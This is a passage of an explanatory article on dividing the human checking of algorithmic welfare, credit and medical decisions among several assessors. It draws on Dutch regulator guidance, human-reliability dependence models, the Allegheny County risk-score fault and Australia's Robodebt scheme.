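# Team-in-the-loop review: dividing the checking of algorithmic decisions among several people

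## What is a team-in-the-loop design?

In team-in-the-loop review, several people share the job of checking a decision that an algorithm helps to make. Welfare agencies, banks and hospitals use algorithms to judge individual cases, such as whether a household qualifies for a benefit, an applicant gets a loan or a scan shows a tumour. Using an algorithm's result in this way is called an *algorithmic assessment*. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", one person who looks at the result before it takes effect and can *override* it, meaning correct it or depart from it. A team-in-the-loop design divides that job among several *assessors*, meaning anyone who checks part of an algorithmic assessment or decides the case.

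The amount of human checking an algorithm gets can vary a good deal within one organisation. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted more than 100 tools that the country's tax administration uses to select cases for extra attention. The authority's *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025), annexes to a letter, contains the tax administration's own answers about these tools. According to those answers, people intervene in more than three quarters of the tools and nobody does in almost 15 per cent, while for a small remainder it is unknown whether anyone does. The authority told the tax administration to find out whether the people who do intervene make a real difference. An organisation that adds a human check therefore also has to decide what that person looks at and whether anyone else looks too.

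### One claim, three ways of checking it

An invented benefit claim illustrates the options. A mother of two applies online for an income-dependent benefit. The *inputs*, the data the algorithm receives about the case, are her declared income, who lives with her, and where they live. From these the algorithm produces three *sub-decisions*, intermediate results used to reach the final output: an estimate of her yearly income, a match between her address and the population register, and a fraud-risk score. The *final output* is a proposal to pay, refuse or investigate the claim.

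The same file could contain two flaws. She earns €1,450.00 a month, but the decimal mark is missing on the form, so the file records €145,000. Her address field is empty because she has a protected address for her own safety. The algorithm, working as its makers intended, then estimates her income at €1.74 million a year, fails to match her address, sharply raises her fraud-risk score, and outputs "investigate".

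Both flaws are based on examples in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, put out for public consultation in March of that year. One is a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud, and the other is an address field that is blank for a good reason. The authority thinks a human assessor would quickly recognise the comma as a typo.

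Real tools tend to do less than this one. The firms Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra & Partners interviewed eleven Dutch public service bodies for *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of automated risk selection. They found that most tools select whom to inspect or which applications staff should examine more closely. Many were simple decision trees. An output of "investigate" is therefore closer to current Dutch practice than a ready-made refusal. Of the fifty bodies that answered the firms' survey question, 22 per cent used such tools, but the firms treat their survey figures as indicative only because the response was low.

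In a design with *one assessor*, that person checks the whole file. She sees the word "investigate", the risk score, and perhaps a button that opens the original form. If she opens the form, she will probably find the missing decimal mark in seconds, but two tendencies make her less likely to think of opening it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's result despite evidence that it is wrong. *Anchoring* is the tendency for the first piece of information to influence later judgment, so an assessor who first sees the claimant described as a "potential fraudster" will read the rest of the file with that label in mind.

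The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises comments from respondents, who pointed out that automation bias can lead to errors of omission as well as commission. An assessor who sends this claimant to the fraud team because of the score makes an error of commission, since she acts on a wrong result. If the slip had instead made a high earner look poor, the algorithm would have proposed "pay" without any warning, and an assessor who accepted that proposal would have made an error of omission.

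*Duplicate review* puts a second assessor on the same material. Both assessors get the file and see "investigate", and ideally each decides without knowing the other's decision. *Arbitration* is the procedure for settling any disagreement between them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, recommends this arrangement as the "4 eyes principle". The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) applies it to decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings. More than one user should oversee these decisions independently, with a documented tie-breaker for disagreements and a record of how often the users agree. The checklist is for self-assessment and does not establish compliance with the law. It also has no item that assigns different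 people to different stages of a decision.

*Staged review* gives the assessors different material. One checks the inputs before the algorithm runs, so she has a form and perhaps a payslip in front of her, and no score. Another examines the sub-decisions: is €1.74 million plausible for this household, and why did the address match fail? Somebody else takes the final output, with whatever the first two have noted, and decides. With A, B and C for the assessors, the three arrangements look like this:

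| Material | One assessor | Duplicate review | Staged review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared income and household data | A | A and B | A |
| Income estimate | A | A and B | B |
| Address match | A | A and B | B |
| Fraud-risk score | A | A and B | B |
| Final output (pay, refuse or investigate) | A | A and B | C |

Reviewers won't necessarily look at everything the table allows them to see. Under duplicate review, A and B can both check only the final output and leave the form unread. Under staged review, checking the form is A's task alone, so if she overlooks the missing decimal mark, B and C can notice it only through its effects. Duplicate review thus adds a second chance to catch the same error, while staged review assigns people to check more steps of the process.

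The number of people and the number of checking points are separate choices. One assessor could check both the inputs and the final output, which would be staged checking without a team. An organisation could also combine the two designs, for instance by having a pair of assessors look at every proposed refusal at the end of a staged process. The distinction matters when reading research because most studies of double checking had two people look at the same thing, and applying their results to staged review requires some further argument.

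Dividing the work among several people also differs from dividing it between one person and an algorithm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a delivery company where a human and an algorithm both receive each customer complaint. The algorithm uses the customer's rating, while the human judges whether the complaint is specific and serious enough, since a vague one may be an attempt to harass the driver. A decision follows only after both assessments. This split is sensible, but it isn't a team-in-the-loop design because only one person assesses the complaint.

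### What the Dutch authority means by the term

The phrase "team-in-the-loop" turns up in three places in the March 2025 document, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens means something different by it each time.

The meaning closest to staged review appears in a passage on timing. A person can step in at the end, once the algorithm has supplied the information for the decision, or earlier, when it has supplied only one aspect of it, or at several points. In the authority's example of the last option, an assessor first checks the input, then evaluates the algorithm's results on certain aspects of the decision, and finally assesses the output. The authority adds that this approach is also called team-in-the-loop, "since different people often perform these tasks".

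The authority says little about the team in this passage. It mainly argues for checking at more than one point, because where a human only checks the output, "the decision has essentially already been made". It accepts that a thorough analysis at the end can still be meaningful. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens summary of the consultation, some respondents were stricter and said that an algorithm should not give the assessor a final decision at all, and that the human should be involved sooner.

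The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in a passage on competence, treats the team as a way to pool knowledge. Some decisions, such as medical ones, demand so much expertise that one person may be unable to master both the subject and the technical side of the algorithm. The authority suggests that the assessors who decide about people then work with colleagues who know how to evaluate the algorithm. For the benefit claim, a caseworker who knows the rules on protected addresses would work with an analyst who knows that the software counts every empty field as a failed match. The two may well work at the same screen at the same time. Because they divide the work by expertise, this is neither duplicate nor staged review, although an organisation could use such a pair at any stage. The authority also asks organisations how the team cooperates, and leaves the answer to them.

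The remaining use is to support the assessors themselves. Deciding about people's lives under time pressure is hard, and the authority mentions team-in-the-loop alongside confidential advisers as a form of support. It spreads the mental load, because "no single assessor is solely responsible for a decision about an individual". Almost any arrangement with more than one person could do that, including two colleagues who talk over the hard cases. Spreading the load doesn't necessarily catch errors, and it might even let some through if everyone assumes that someone else has read the form.

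Respondents in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens summary raise the opposite concern about responsibility. They warn against shifting it onto individual assessors when mistakes often stem from wider choices about the system, and they suggest dividing roles more explicitly. The two concerns are compatible only if a shared decision comes with a clear record of who was supposed to check what.

Using one label for all these designs can cause confusion. An organisation could truthfully report that it has a team in the loop when three colleagues discuss every final output but nobody ever opens the application form. To judge whether a design brings more errors to light, readers need to know which people look at which material, and in what order.

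These three uses come from a consultation draft, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later revised. It announced the final guidance in July 2025 in a press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The summary of responses lists no comment on team-in-the-loop, so the consultation gave the authority no evident reason to drop or redefine the term. That is weak evidence about the final wording, and the draft's definitions cannot be taken as the authority's settled position. About two weeks later, in August, the authority cited the final guidance in its letter to the tax administration. The letter sets out the conditions for meaningful human intervention (involvement substantial enough that the law does not treat the decision as solely automated) in terms of a single employee, who needs the relevant data and the competence to decide, and must be able to go against the algorithm.

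### Where the term comes from

The Dutch document cites no source for the phrase, but the phrase dates back at least to 2022, when Deborah Morgan and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, presented the idea in a workshop paper. They developed it further in a 2023 preprint.

Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) observe in *'Team-in-the-loop'* that teams, often hierarchical ones, frequently make high-stakes public decisions, following both written and unwritten rules. Their main example is the health service in England and Wales, where an experienced consultant puts extra questions to a junior doctor about a case, or specialists from several fields meet to agree on a treatment plan. Much of the debate about human oversight focuses instead on a decision-maker who is "in the loop" and can step in to prevent harm. In their view, this misses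 much of the checking that professionals do on one another.

Morgan and colleagues start from an existing team and ask how adding an algorithm may change the rules its members work by, whereas the Dutch authority starts from the algorithm and considers when one assessor is too few. This difference matters in practice because a team that formed around a job does not necessarily divide the work into inputs, sub-decisions and final output. In a multidisciplinary meeting, people with different expertise discuss one patient, which is closer to the Dutch authority's pairing of caseworkers and technical colleagues than to a sequence of separate checks. A consultant who goes over a junior's reasoning is doing something closer to duplicate review, except that the consultant has already heard the junior's answer.

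Neither work tests whether teams catch more errors than individuals. Morgan and colleagues draw mostly on published literature, broadly sketch one clinical setting and call for empirical research; the Dutch document is practical guidance. The British work adds a reason to look at the existing staff before designing anything new. A benefits office may already have a clerk who verifies documents, a caseworker who applies the rules and a supervisor who signs off refusals. Once the office brings in an algorithm, it has to decide which of them sees the fraud-risk score, and whether the clerk checks the declared income before the software processes it.

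## Why might divided checking catch more errors, and how many more?

There are four reasons to expect a team to find errors that one assessor misses. Some errors are visible only at the stage where they arise. Few people know both the case and the algorithm. An assessor who has not seen the score cannot be anchored by it, and one person cannot push a bad decision through when others have to agree. Some of these are reasons to check at more points, which a single assessor could do with enough time, so they may not require extra people.

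### Errors that show at only one stage

Suppose the mother applying for the benefit had swapped two digits instead of losing the decimal mark. Her payslip shows €1,450 a month, but she enters €1,540 on the form, so the algorithm estimates her yearly income at €18,480 instead of €17,400. The estimate looks plausible, so an assessor at the end of the process would have no reason to question it, and neither would a second assessor looking at the same screen. Anyone who compares the payslip with the form can find the error in seconds.

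Other errors arise only after a clerk has checked the form. The claimant's blank address field is correct, so the clerk has nothing to change, and the mistake happens when the software processes it. Some faults can be seen only by comparing files. Thirty failed matches, all for people with protected addresses, point to a design flaw, though any one of them would look like a glitch.

A radiology example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the work similarly. The radiologist looks for false positives and false negatives in individual results and can override them. A clinical safety officer reviews patterns across many scans to see whether they lead to too much or too little treatment. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The example illustrates a design and doesn't measure what each role catches, but it shows why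 having three people check the same scan would be a poor substitute, since one scan can't show patterns across many.

The timing of a check matters too, because an error can do damage until somebody finds it. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give the example of a valve that a technician may leave in the wrong position after a quarterly test of the emergency coolant. Two monthly checks that each catch 95 per cent of such errors cut the share of time that the coolant is unavailable by a factor of only about 2.5, because the valve stays in the wrong position for a month before anyone first looks. A benefits office that corrects an income figure after several months of wrong payments has the same problem.

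The basic argument is that nobody can compare a form with a payslip they do not have, which is close to a matter of logic. This is a reason to check at several points, but not to divide the checks among several people, since one assessor could do them all.

### Knowing the case and knowing the algorithm

The need for different kinds of expertise is a better reason to involve more people. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that evaluating an algorithm can be harder than making the decision itself, and that an assessor with no insight into the algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole process. Morgan and colleagues likewise argue that auditing and overseeing these systems takes diverse teams with both professional expertise and knowledge of the context. A caseworker who would need years to learn the software can't make up for that with extra time on each file.

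*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) claims that oversight becomes easier when a team is responsible for it, because stepping in becomes part of ordinary teamwork. It also warns that managing risk and keeping control may become harder if a company wants AI to work as a member of most of its teams.

Members of a single team also face the problem of combining what they know. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) point out in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that nobody ever fully communicates what they know to another person, so two people who can each process a given amount of information in a month are not equivalent to one person who can process twice as much.

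This can go wrong in the protected address example, where the caseworker and the analyst each know only half of why the match failed. If the two sit at the same screen, they will probably work it out. But if the analyst checks the sub-decisions on Monday and writes "address: no match", the caseworker reading this on Thursday may take it as a finding about the claimant. So the argument from expertise supports pooling knowledge on a case more clearly than staged review, where the experts may never talk.

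### An assessor who has not seen the score

An algorithm's score can anchor only those reviewers who have seen it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, citing earlier research, reports that assessors are more likely to judge something a risk when they see the algorithm's risk score. It also gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, then learns that an algorithm has rated the applicant 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer may start to doubt their own judgement, which is harder to express than a number.

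Staged review protects the input assessor from this because she does her work before there is a score. But if the office only sends her files that the algorithm has already selected, receiving a file is a sign that something is wrong with it. Most of the Dutch tools described earlier do select files for review. Mixing in randomly chosen files, which the Dutch authority suggests as a way to keep assessors alert, would weaken the signal.

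The final assessor sees both the score and her colleagues' notes. A note such as "Inputs checked, no problems found" could discourage her from opening the form as much as a low risk score would. An office can hide the notes until she has formed a view, but then she forms it without knowing what her colleagues learned.

An unanchored judgement does not always need a second person. Assessors can make some decisions before the algorithm gives any input, and the office can then compare their decisions with the algorithm's output, a technique that the Dutch authority calls *cognitive forcing*. A single assessor could do the same on every file by checking the form before opening the score. But she cannot forget the score afterwards. If she has a doubt and returns to the form, she already knows the algorithm's answer, whereas a colleague who has not seen the score could still read the form fresh.

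### No single person can push a decision through

This section has so far assumed that assessors are honest. Accountants have long used *separation of duties* to guard against dishonest staff. The employee who orders goods does not also confirm their delivery and pay the invoice, so paying an invented supplier takes at least two dishonest people. The rule is also common in computer security, where administrators set up payment systems so that whoever enters a payment cannot also release it. Separation of duties is the familiar form of checking closest to staged review, because different people handle different steps. However, its main purpose is to prevent abuse, and three honest people can each do their step and still miss a typing error.

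Democratic theory has a broader version of the idea, *institutionalised distrust*. Courts, elections and limited terms of office all guard against officials who are incompetent or have bad motives, and this is a large part of why citizens can reasonably trust these institutions. A jury has twelve members partly because it is harder to corrupt twelve people than one. Similarly, when an assessor's word is not final, it matters less if she is bored, short of time or has a personal stake in the result.

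The case for divided checking is weaker for honest mistakes. People with different experience may cancel out each other's biases, but a group can also amplify an error that its members share. Two people are usually too few to average out their errors, and when they disagree, the office still has to find out who is right.

Separation also fails when everyone has the same bad incentive. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an intermediary that handles claims for insurers and instructs both the algorithm's designers and its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Adding two more assessors under the same instruction would help very little. Requiring three approvals for every payment also has a drawback, because although it prevents one person from pushing a payment through alone, it lets any of the three hold up a payment that the claimant is entitled to.

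This is the one reason of the four that a lone assessor cannot satisfy at all, however much time she has.

### How much a second check adds

Let p₁ be the chance that the first assessor catches a given error, p₂ the chance that the second does, and so on up to n assessors. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, the chance that everybody misses the error is

P(all miss) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

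Two assessors who each catch 80 per cent of errors would together miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. A third would bring this down to 0.8 per cent. On this arithmetic, an organisation could get as close to perfection as it liked by hiring more people. Sah (1991) discusses a similar theorem by Moore and Shannon, which shows that a completely reliable system can consist of unreliable components, but only if there are infinitely many of them, which would make the cost infinite.

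The larger problem is the assumption of *independence of checks*, meaning that one person's misses are unrelated to another's. Swain and Guttmann consider a person B who checks the work of a person A. If the two are equally accurate and fully independent, the chance that A errs and B fails to notice is the square of A's error rate. They call this situation "most unusual". At the other extreme, B misses all of A's errors, which they also think unlikely. Real cases normally fall between the two.

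Their example of two neighbouring valves shows how much can depend on this. An operator has a 1 in 100 chance of forgetting to reopen a valve after maintenance, and the system fails only if both valves stay shut. Treating the two acts as independent gives a failure chance of 1 in 10,000. But if an operator who forgets one valve is certain to forget the other, the chance is 1 in 100, a hundred times higher.

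Two assessors can miss the same errors because one influences the other, as when one sees the other's tick and looks less closely. Their misses can also have a common cause. If both see the label "potential fraudster", or both learned the same wrong rule in a training course, they are likely to be wrong about the same claimants.

Swain and Guttmann defined five levels of dependence for cases without data. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates the formulas from the 1983 edition of Swain and Guttmann's handbook. In the table below, k is the second assessor's miss rate when the checks are independent. The last two columns use a miss rate of 0.2 for both assessors.

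| Dependence | Chance that the second misses, given that the first missed | With k = 0.2 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 31.4% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

The chance that a second assessor also misses an error is a + (1 − a)k, where k is their chance of missing it when working independently and a is the degree of dependence, set at 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 per cent. The first assessor misses 20 of every 100 errors. An independent colleague would find 16 of those 20, and a highly dependent one (a = 50 per cent) would find only 8.

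Low dependence does little harm in the table because the assessors there are not very accurate. The more accurate the assessors are, the greater the relative effect of a small amount of dependence. If two assessors each miss 1 per cent of errors, independent checks would jointly miss 1 error in 10,000, and low dependence raises this about sixfold.

These levels are not measurements. Swain and Guttmann say that much of the handbook rests on their own judgement, and that analysts should use real data where they have it. Their dependence chapter is mainly about successive tasks by one person, and it leaves out negative dependence, where one failure makes the next less likely, for example because two workers are rivals. According to Yang and Park, the values 5, 14.3 and 50 per cent never had a documented basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

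Yang and Park have begun to estimate the degree of dependence from experiments in which student operators ran a simplified nuclear simulator. For one pair of steps, the students failed the earlier step in 5 of 15 runs, and in one of those five they also failed the later step. That 20 per cent failure rate, compared with an assumed basic failure rate of 0.1 per cent for the later step, gives a degree of dependence of about 20 per cent. Across the eight pairs in the paper's worked table, the estimates range from 20 to 100 per cent.

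Each of these estimates rests on only one or two joint failures, and a pair with none would have had an estimate of zero. The data also concern one operator's successive actions, so they are weak evidence of how often a second person repeats the first person's miss. In the paper's regression, dependence was lower when the two actions took place in different parts of the interface, but higher when they involved different kinds of mental activity. Yang and Park tentatively attribute the higher dependence to such actions being successive phases of one task, such as a diagnosis followed by an action. If something similar holds for teams, giving assessors different screens may help, while passing a conclusion from one stage to the next may also pass on any error in it. This inference deserves little weight until someone tests it with actual teams.

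### The benefits office in numbers

The dependence formulas fit duplicate review best, because they describe a second chance to catch the same error. Staged review also gives people a chance to catch errors that no one would otherwise have checked for. An invented example shows how much difference this can make.

Suppose the algorithm processes 10,000 claims and gets 400 wrong, with 200 of the errors arising in the inputs, 120 in the sub-decisions and 80 at the end. A single final assessor catches 20 per cent of the input errors, 25 per cent of the sub-decision errors and 60 per cent of the end-stage errors. The office then adds one assessor who catches 60 per cent of input errors and another who catches 50 per cent of sub-decision errors. Each new assessor finds only errors from their own stage, and the final assessor catches the same percentages as before of the errors that remain.

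| Where the error arises | Wrong results | Found by one final assessor | Found by the added assessor | Then found by the final assessor | Found by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 200 | 40 | 120 | 16 | 136 |
| Sub-decisions | 120 | 30 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| End | 80 | 48 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 400 | 118 | 180 | 79 | 259 |

The team finds 259 errors, compared with 118 for a single final assessor. Most of the gain comes from the input assessor, because half of the errors arise in the inputs and the final assessor is bad at spotting them. The gain could be small with a different mix of errors. If 320 of the 400 errors arose at the final stage and 40 at each earlier stage, a single final assessor would find 210 and the team 244, which may not justify two more salaries.

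The office could instead have had each of the three people check the whole final output. The next table compares the two designs, using Swain and Guttmann's formulas for errors that more than one person could catch.

| Arrangement | Independent checks | High dependence | Complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final assessor | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| Duplicate review by three final assessors | 242 | 186 | 118 |
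| Staged review by three assessors | 259 | 244 | 228 |

With fully independent checks, the two designs catch nearly the same number of errors, because three independent checks that each have a 20 per cent chance of catching an error have an almost 50 per cent chance together. If the assessors tend to miss the same things, duplicate review loses much or all of its advantage. Staged review keeps most of its advantage, because 180 of its 259 catches come from people looking at something for the first time. On these numbers, the best argument for staged review is that it depends less on independence, which is hard to achieve.

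This advantage follows from the assumption that the added assessors are much better at checking their own stages than the final assessor is. An office would have to estimate these rates from its own cases, which is difficult because it has no record of the errors that everyone missed.

Team members may also put in less effort when they know that others share responsibility for the checking, an effect called *social loafing*. If all three assessors work at half effort, so that every catch rate halves, the team finds about 139 errors, only 21 more than one assessor at full effort. If catch rates fell to about 42 per cent of their original level, the team would do no better than that single assessor.

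### One assessor with the team's time

The team finds 259 errors and the single assessor finds 118, but she has only a third of the team's time. A fair comparison would give her as much time as the team. She could then check the inputs before the algorithm runs, go through the sub-decisions, and review the final output. If she is as good at each stage as the specialists are, she also finds 259 errors, or between 228 and 259 if errors she misses at one stage are ones she is more likely to miss later.

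A team's advantage therefore has to come from something other than added hours. It might come from expertise that one person cannot acquire, or from a colleague who can look at the form without knowing the score. Separation of duties always requires a second person. Sah and Stiglitz add that a group may reach better decisions than any one member could because individuals can absorb only so much information in a limited time. Giving a single assessor three times as long per file may also be impractical if the office has to decide all 10,000 claims this month.

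But dividing the checking means that assessors have to pass information to each other. One person who notices a strange employer name on the form will remember it when the income estimate looks odd. In a team, the input assessor has to write it down, and the next assessor has to read it and see why it matters. A study that compares a team with one assessor, without giving that assessor more time, can't separate the benefit of extra people from the benefit of extra work.

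### Sound cases that get stopped

Every extra assessor can also wrongly object. Sah and Stiglitz modelled this trade-off for economic organisations in which two decision-makers accept or reject projects and sometimes misjudge them. In a *hierarchy*, both must accept the project. In a *polyarchy*, a project that one rejects goes to the other, and acceptance by either is enough. Both see the same project, so in the terms used here this is a model of duplicate review.

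If each of two people accepts a given project with probability p, a hierarchy, where both must accept, accepts it with probability p², and a polyarchy, where either can accept, does so with probability p + (1 − p)p. The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Switching between the two arrangements therefore cannot reduce both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections unless the people also get better at judging.

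For the benefits office, "accepting" means letting the algorithm's result take effect. If any of three assessors can stop a case, and each wrongly stops 5 per cent of sound ones, then 0.95³, or 85.7 per cent, of sound cases get past all three, and about 14 per cent of claimants with correct results have to wait. Of the 9,600 sound cases in the example, three assessors would stop about 1,369, compared with 480 for one. The office would catch 141 more errors but wrongly delay 889 more people, roughly six for each extra error caught. If the assessors tend to make the same false objections, they would stop fewer sound cases, down to 480 if they always make the same ones.

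Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose two assessors each stop 80 per cent of wrong results and 5 per cent of sound ones, and 4 per cent of results are wrong, as before. Under Sah and Stiglitz's model, letting either assessor stop a case is better than requiring both to object only if letting a wrong result through does more than about seven times the harm of stopping a sound one. A false fraud accusation could easily do that much harm, but a €10 overpayment could easily do less. The threshold rises as the algorithm improves, because there are more sound cases to disrupt and fewer errors to find.

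Voting is a compromise. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the analysis to committees and ask how large they should be and how much agreement they should require, given that evaluation costs money. The possible rules for three independent assessors of the same quality as above compare as follows.

| Who must object to stop a case | Wrong results stopped | Sound cases stopped |
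|---|---|---|
| A single assessor, working alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% |

A two-out-of-three vote beats the lone assessor on both counts, but it only works under duplicate review, where all three have examined the same thing. Under staged review, the input assessor who found the swapped digits would lose the vote to two colleagues who never saw the payslip. Her objection has to count on its own, so the office cannot use a majority vote to filter out false alarms.

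Alternatively, someone can re-examine the particular point that an assessor objected to, which is a form of arbitration. If the arbiter judges 90 per cent of stopped cases correctly, the number of sound cases held up falls from 1,369 to about 137, and 233 of the 259 real errors that the team caught are still caught. However, the arbiter must review about 1,600 files.

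## What can be caught in the inputs and the sub-decisions?

In the invented benefits office, one added assessor caught 60 per cent of the input errors and another caught half of the errors in the sub-decisions. Whether real assessors could do as well depends on the kind of error and on what they can check it against. An assessor can easily spot a missing decimal mark by looking at a payslip, but may have nothing to compare with a wrong risk score that a computer derived from several hundred records.

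### Four kinds of input error

Input data can be wrong, missing, outdated or misread. A *wrong* value doesn't match the facts, like the €145,000 in the mother's file. Unless the value is absurd, a reviewer needs a second source to find the error. Correct data can also be linked to the wrong person. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees immediately that the software has linked it to the wrong employee. But the manager has never had instructions for changing anything in the system, so the error goes uncorrected. Fear can also keep people from correcting errors, as it did among employment office staff in Poland, who knew that the system recorded every change.

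The mother's blank address field is an example of *missing* data, but a clerk who filled it in would put a secret location into a file that many colleagues can open. The file needs a code for "protected address", and the software needs a rule for handling that code. Other gaps are simple oversights, and the assessor may have to ask the claimant for the information. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants assessors to have room to do this, but warns that people may experience the request as negative and that further investigation can itself affect them significantly. An input check that sends a letter about every empty field can therefore burden claimants.

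*Outdated* data were correct when recorded but no longer are. If the mother's partner moved out in March and the population register still lists him in May, the software will count his income as part of the household's. Checking the file against the register won't reveal the error, because the error comes from the register.

*Misread* data are accurate, but a person or system draws the wrong conclusion from them. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, but the employee had been at the dentist. The clock-in time is correct, so an assessor who only verifies data would miss the error. Someone has to know the circumstances, or ask about them, to catch it.

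Some facts never become inputs because the form has no field for them, so even a careful input assessor can't check them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens contrasts today's online form with a civil servant who once discussed a family's finances with them at home.

### What call workers did with wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond to wrong inputs in real cases. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to *screen in* a report of neglect or abuse (send it for investigation) or screen it out. They have had a risk score to help them since August 2016. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 of these reports.

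The score combined the results of two models. For each child, one model estimated the chance that the county would place the child outside the home, and the other estimated the chance of another call about the same child. The software converted both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and showed the worker only the highest number for any child in the report. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the report also got a "mandatory screen-in" flag. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged report.

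The fault was in the database queries, which wrongly returned zeros for some inputs. A family with a history in the county's records could therefore be scored as if it had none. Some inputs were also out of date, for instance because the county had since identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. As a result, the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one correct inputs would have produced, though usually not by much.

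The workers could not see the zeros because the tool displayed a number without an explanation or the values behind it. But they had heard or read what the caller reported, and they could look up the family in the county's data system, where the correct values were still available.

They seem to have made good use of this. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. The investigations suggest that they were right. Of the reports they screened in, the county offered services in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15 per cent of the rest.

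Workers were less good at discounting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only at the top of the scale. There, workers followed the recommendation to investigate in 66 per cent of all flagged reports and 57 per cent of those that should not have been flagged.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with the same main title, reanalysed the episode. The zeros did not affect families at random, so underestimated cases may have been riskier than even their correct scores suggested. A high screen-in rate therefore shows that workers relied on other information too, but it doesn't prove that they noticed anything wrong with the score. After adjustment for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, underestimated reports had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in compared with correctly scored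 reports whose correct score was the same.

The follow-up is less reassuring about the flags, although only 41 reports had a wrong one. Workers appeared more likely to screen these in than similar reports without a flag, and the resulting investigations appeared less likely to lead to services. Both differences are uncertain with so few cases, but together they hint at automation bias. This is compatible with the earlier result, since workers can trust a wrong flag less than a right one and still give it too much weight.

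The supervisor's role may have contributed. Workers had to persuade a supervisor only when they disagreed with the flag, which resembles duplicate review for decisions that go against the algorithm. This can stop careless overrides, but it can also discourage justified ones, and nobody checks the decision when a worker wrongly accepts a flag. Because the study is retrospective, it cannot separate the supervisor's effect from everything else about these cases.

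The county has since changed the rules. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), published by its human services department, describes one default for screening reports in and another for screening them out. A report is now preset to "screen out" if the score is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven years old. Intake supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do.

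Who looks at a case also matters. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which builds on the same fault, found that senior call workers screened in more reports than junior and temporary colleagues with similar cases and the same scores. A higher rate isn't necessarily better, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that experience helped, since many of the workers had learned to read the raw records before there was a score. They wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

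This evidence is about individual workers who could see the original records, with a supervisor involved in some overrides. Nobody had the job of checking the inputs. The overrides corrected individual decisions, but the queries kept returning zeros until the county discovered the fault. A dedicated input assessor might have found it sooner if she could compare the values the software had used with the original records. If she had seen only the software's copy, a zero would have looked like a family with no history.

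De-Arteaga and colleagues can't say whether call workers should have seen those values too. Seeing them might have helped the workers notice the fault, but the workers might also have trusted the neat summary and stopped opening the original records, which would have made errors of omission more likely. Dividing the work can avoid this dilemma, because one person can compare the two sets of values while the person who decides the case goes directly to the records.

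### What happened when Australia dropped a check

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed most of the human checking from a similar process. The welfare agency compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. Before the scheme, staff looked into mismatches and could ask an employer for payslips. Under the scheme, recipients had to explain mismatches themselves. If they didn't, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

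Suppose someone earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$16,900 for the year, which averages A$650 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates A$650 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$8,450 in total, although the person earned nothing in that period.

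Every input in this example is correct, including the total in the tax record and the amounts the claimant reported. An assessor who verified both would have found nothing to correct, because the mistake is to treat a yearly average as the claimant's income in a particular fortnight. A payslip shows the mistake immediately, but the scheme left recipients to find one, sometimes for a job they had left years before. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt, and it later refunded or cancelled the debts of hundreds of thousands of people.

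### Correct inputs can still give unfair results

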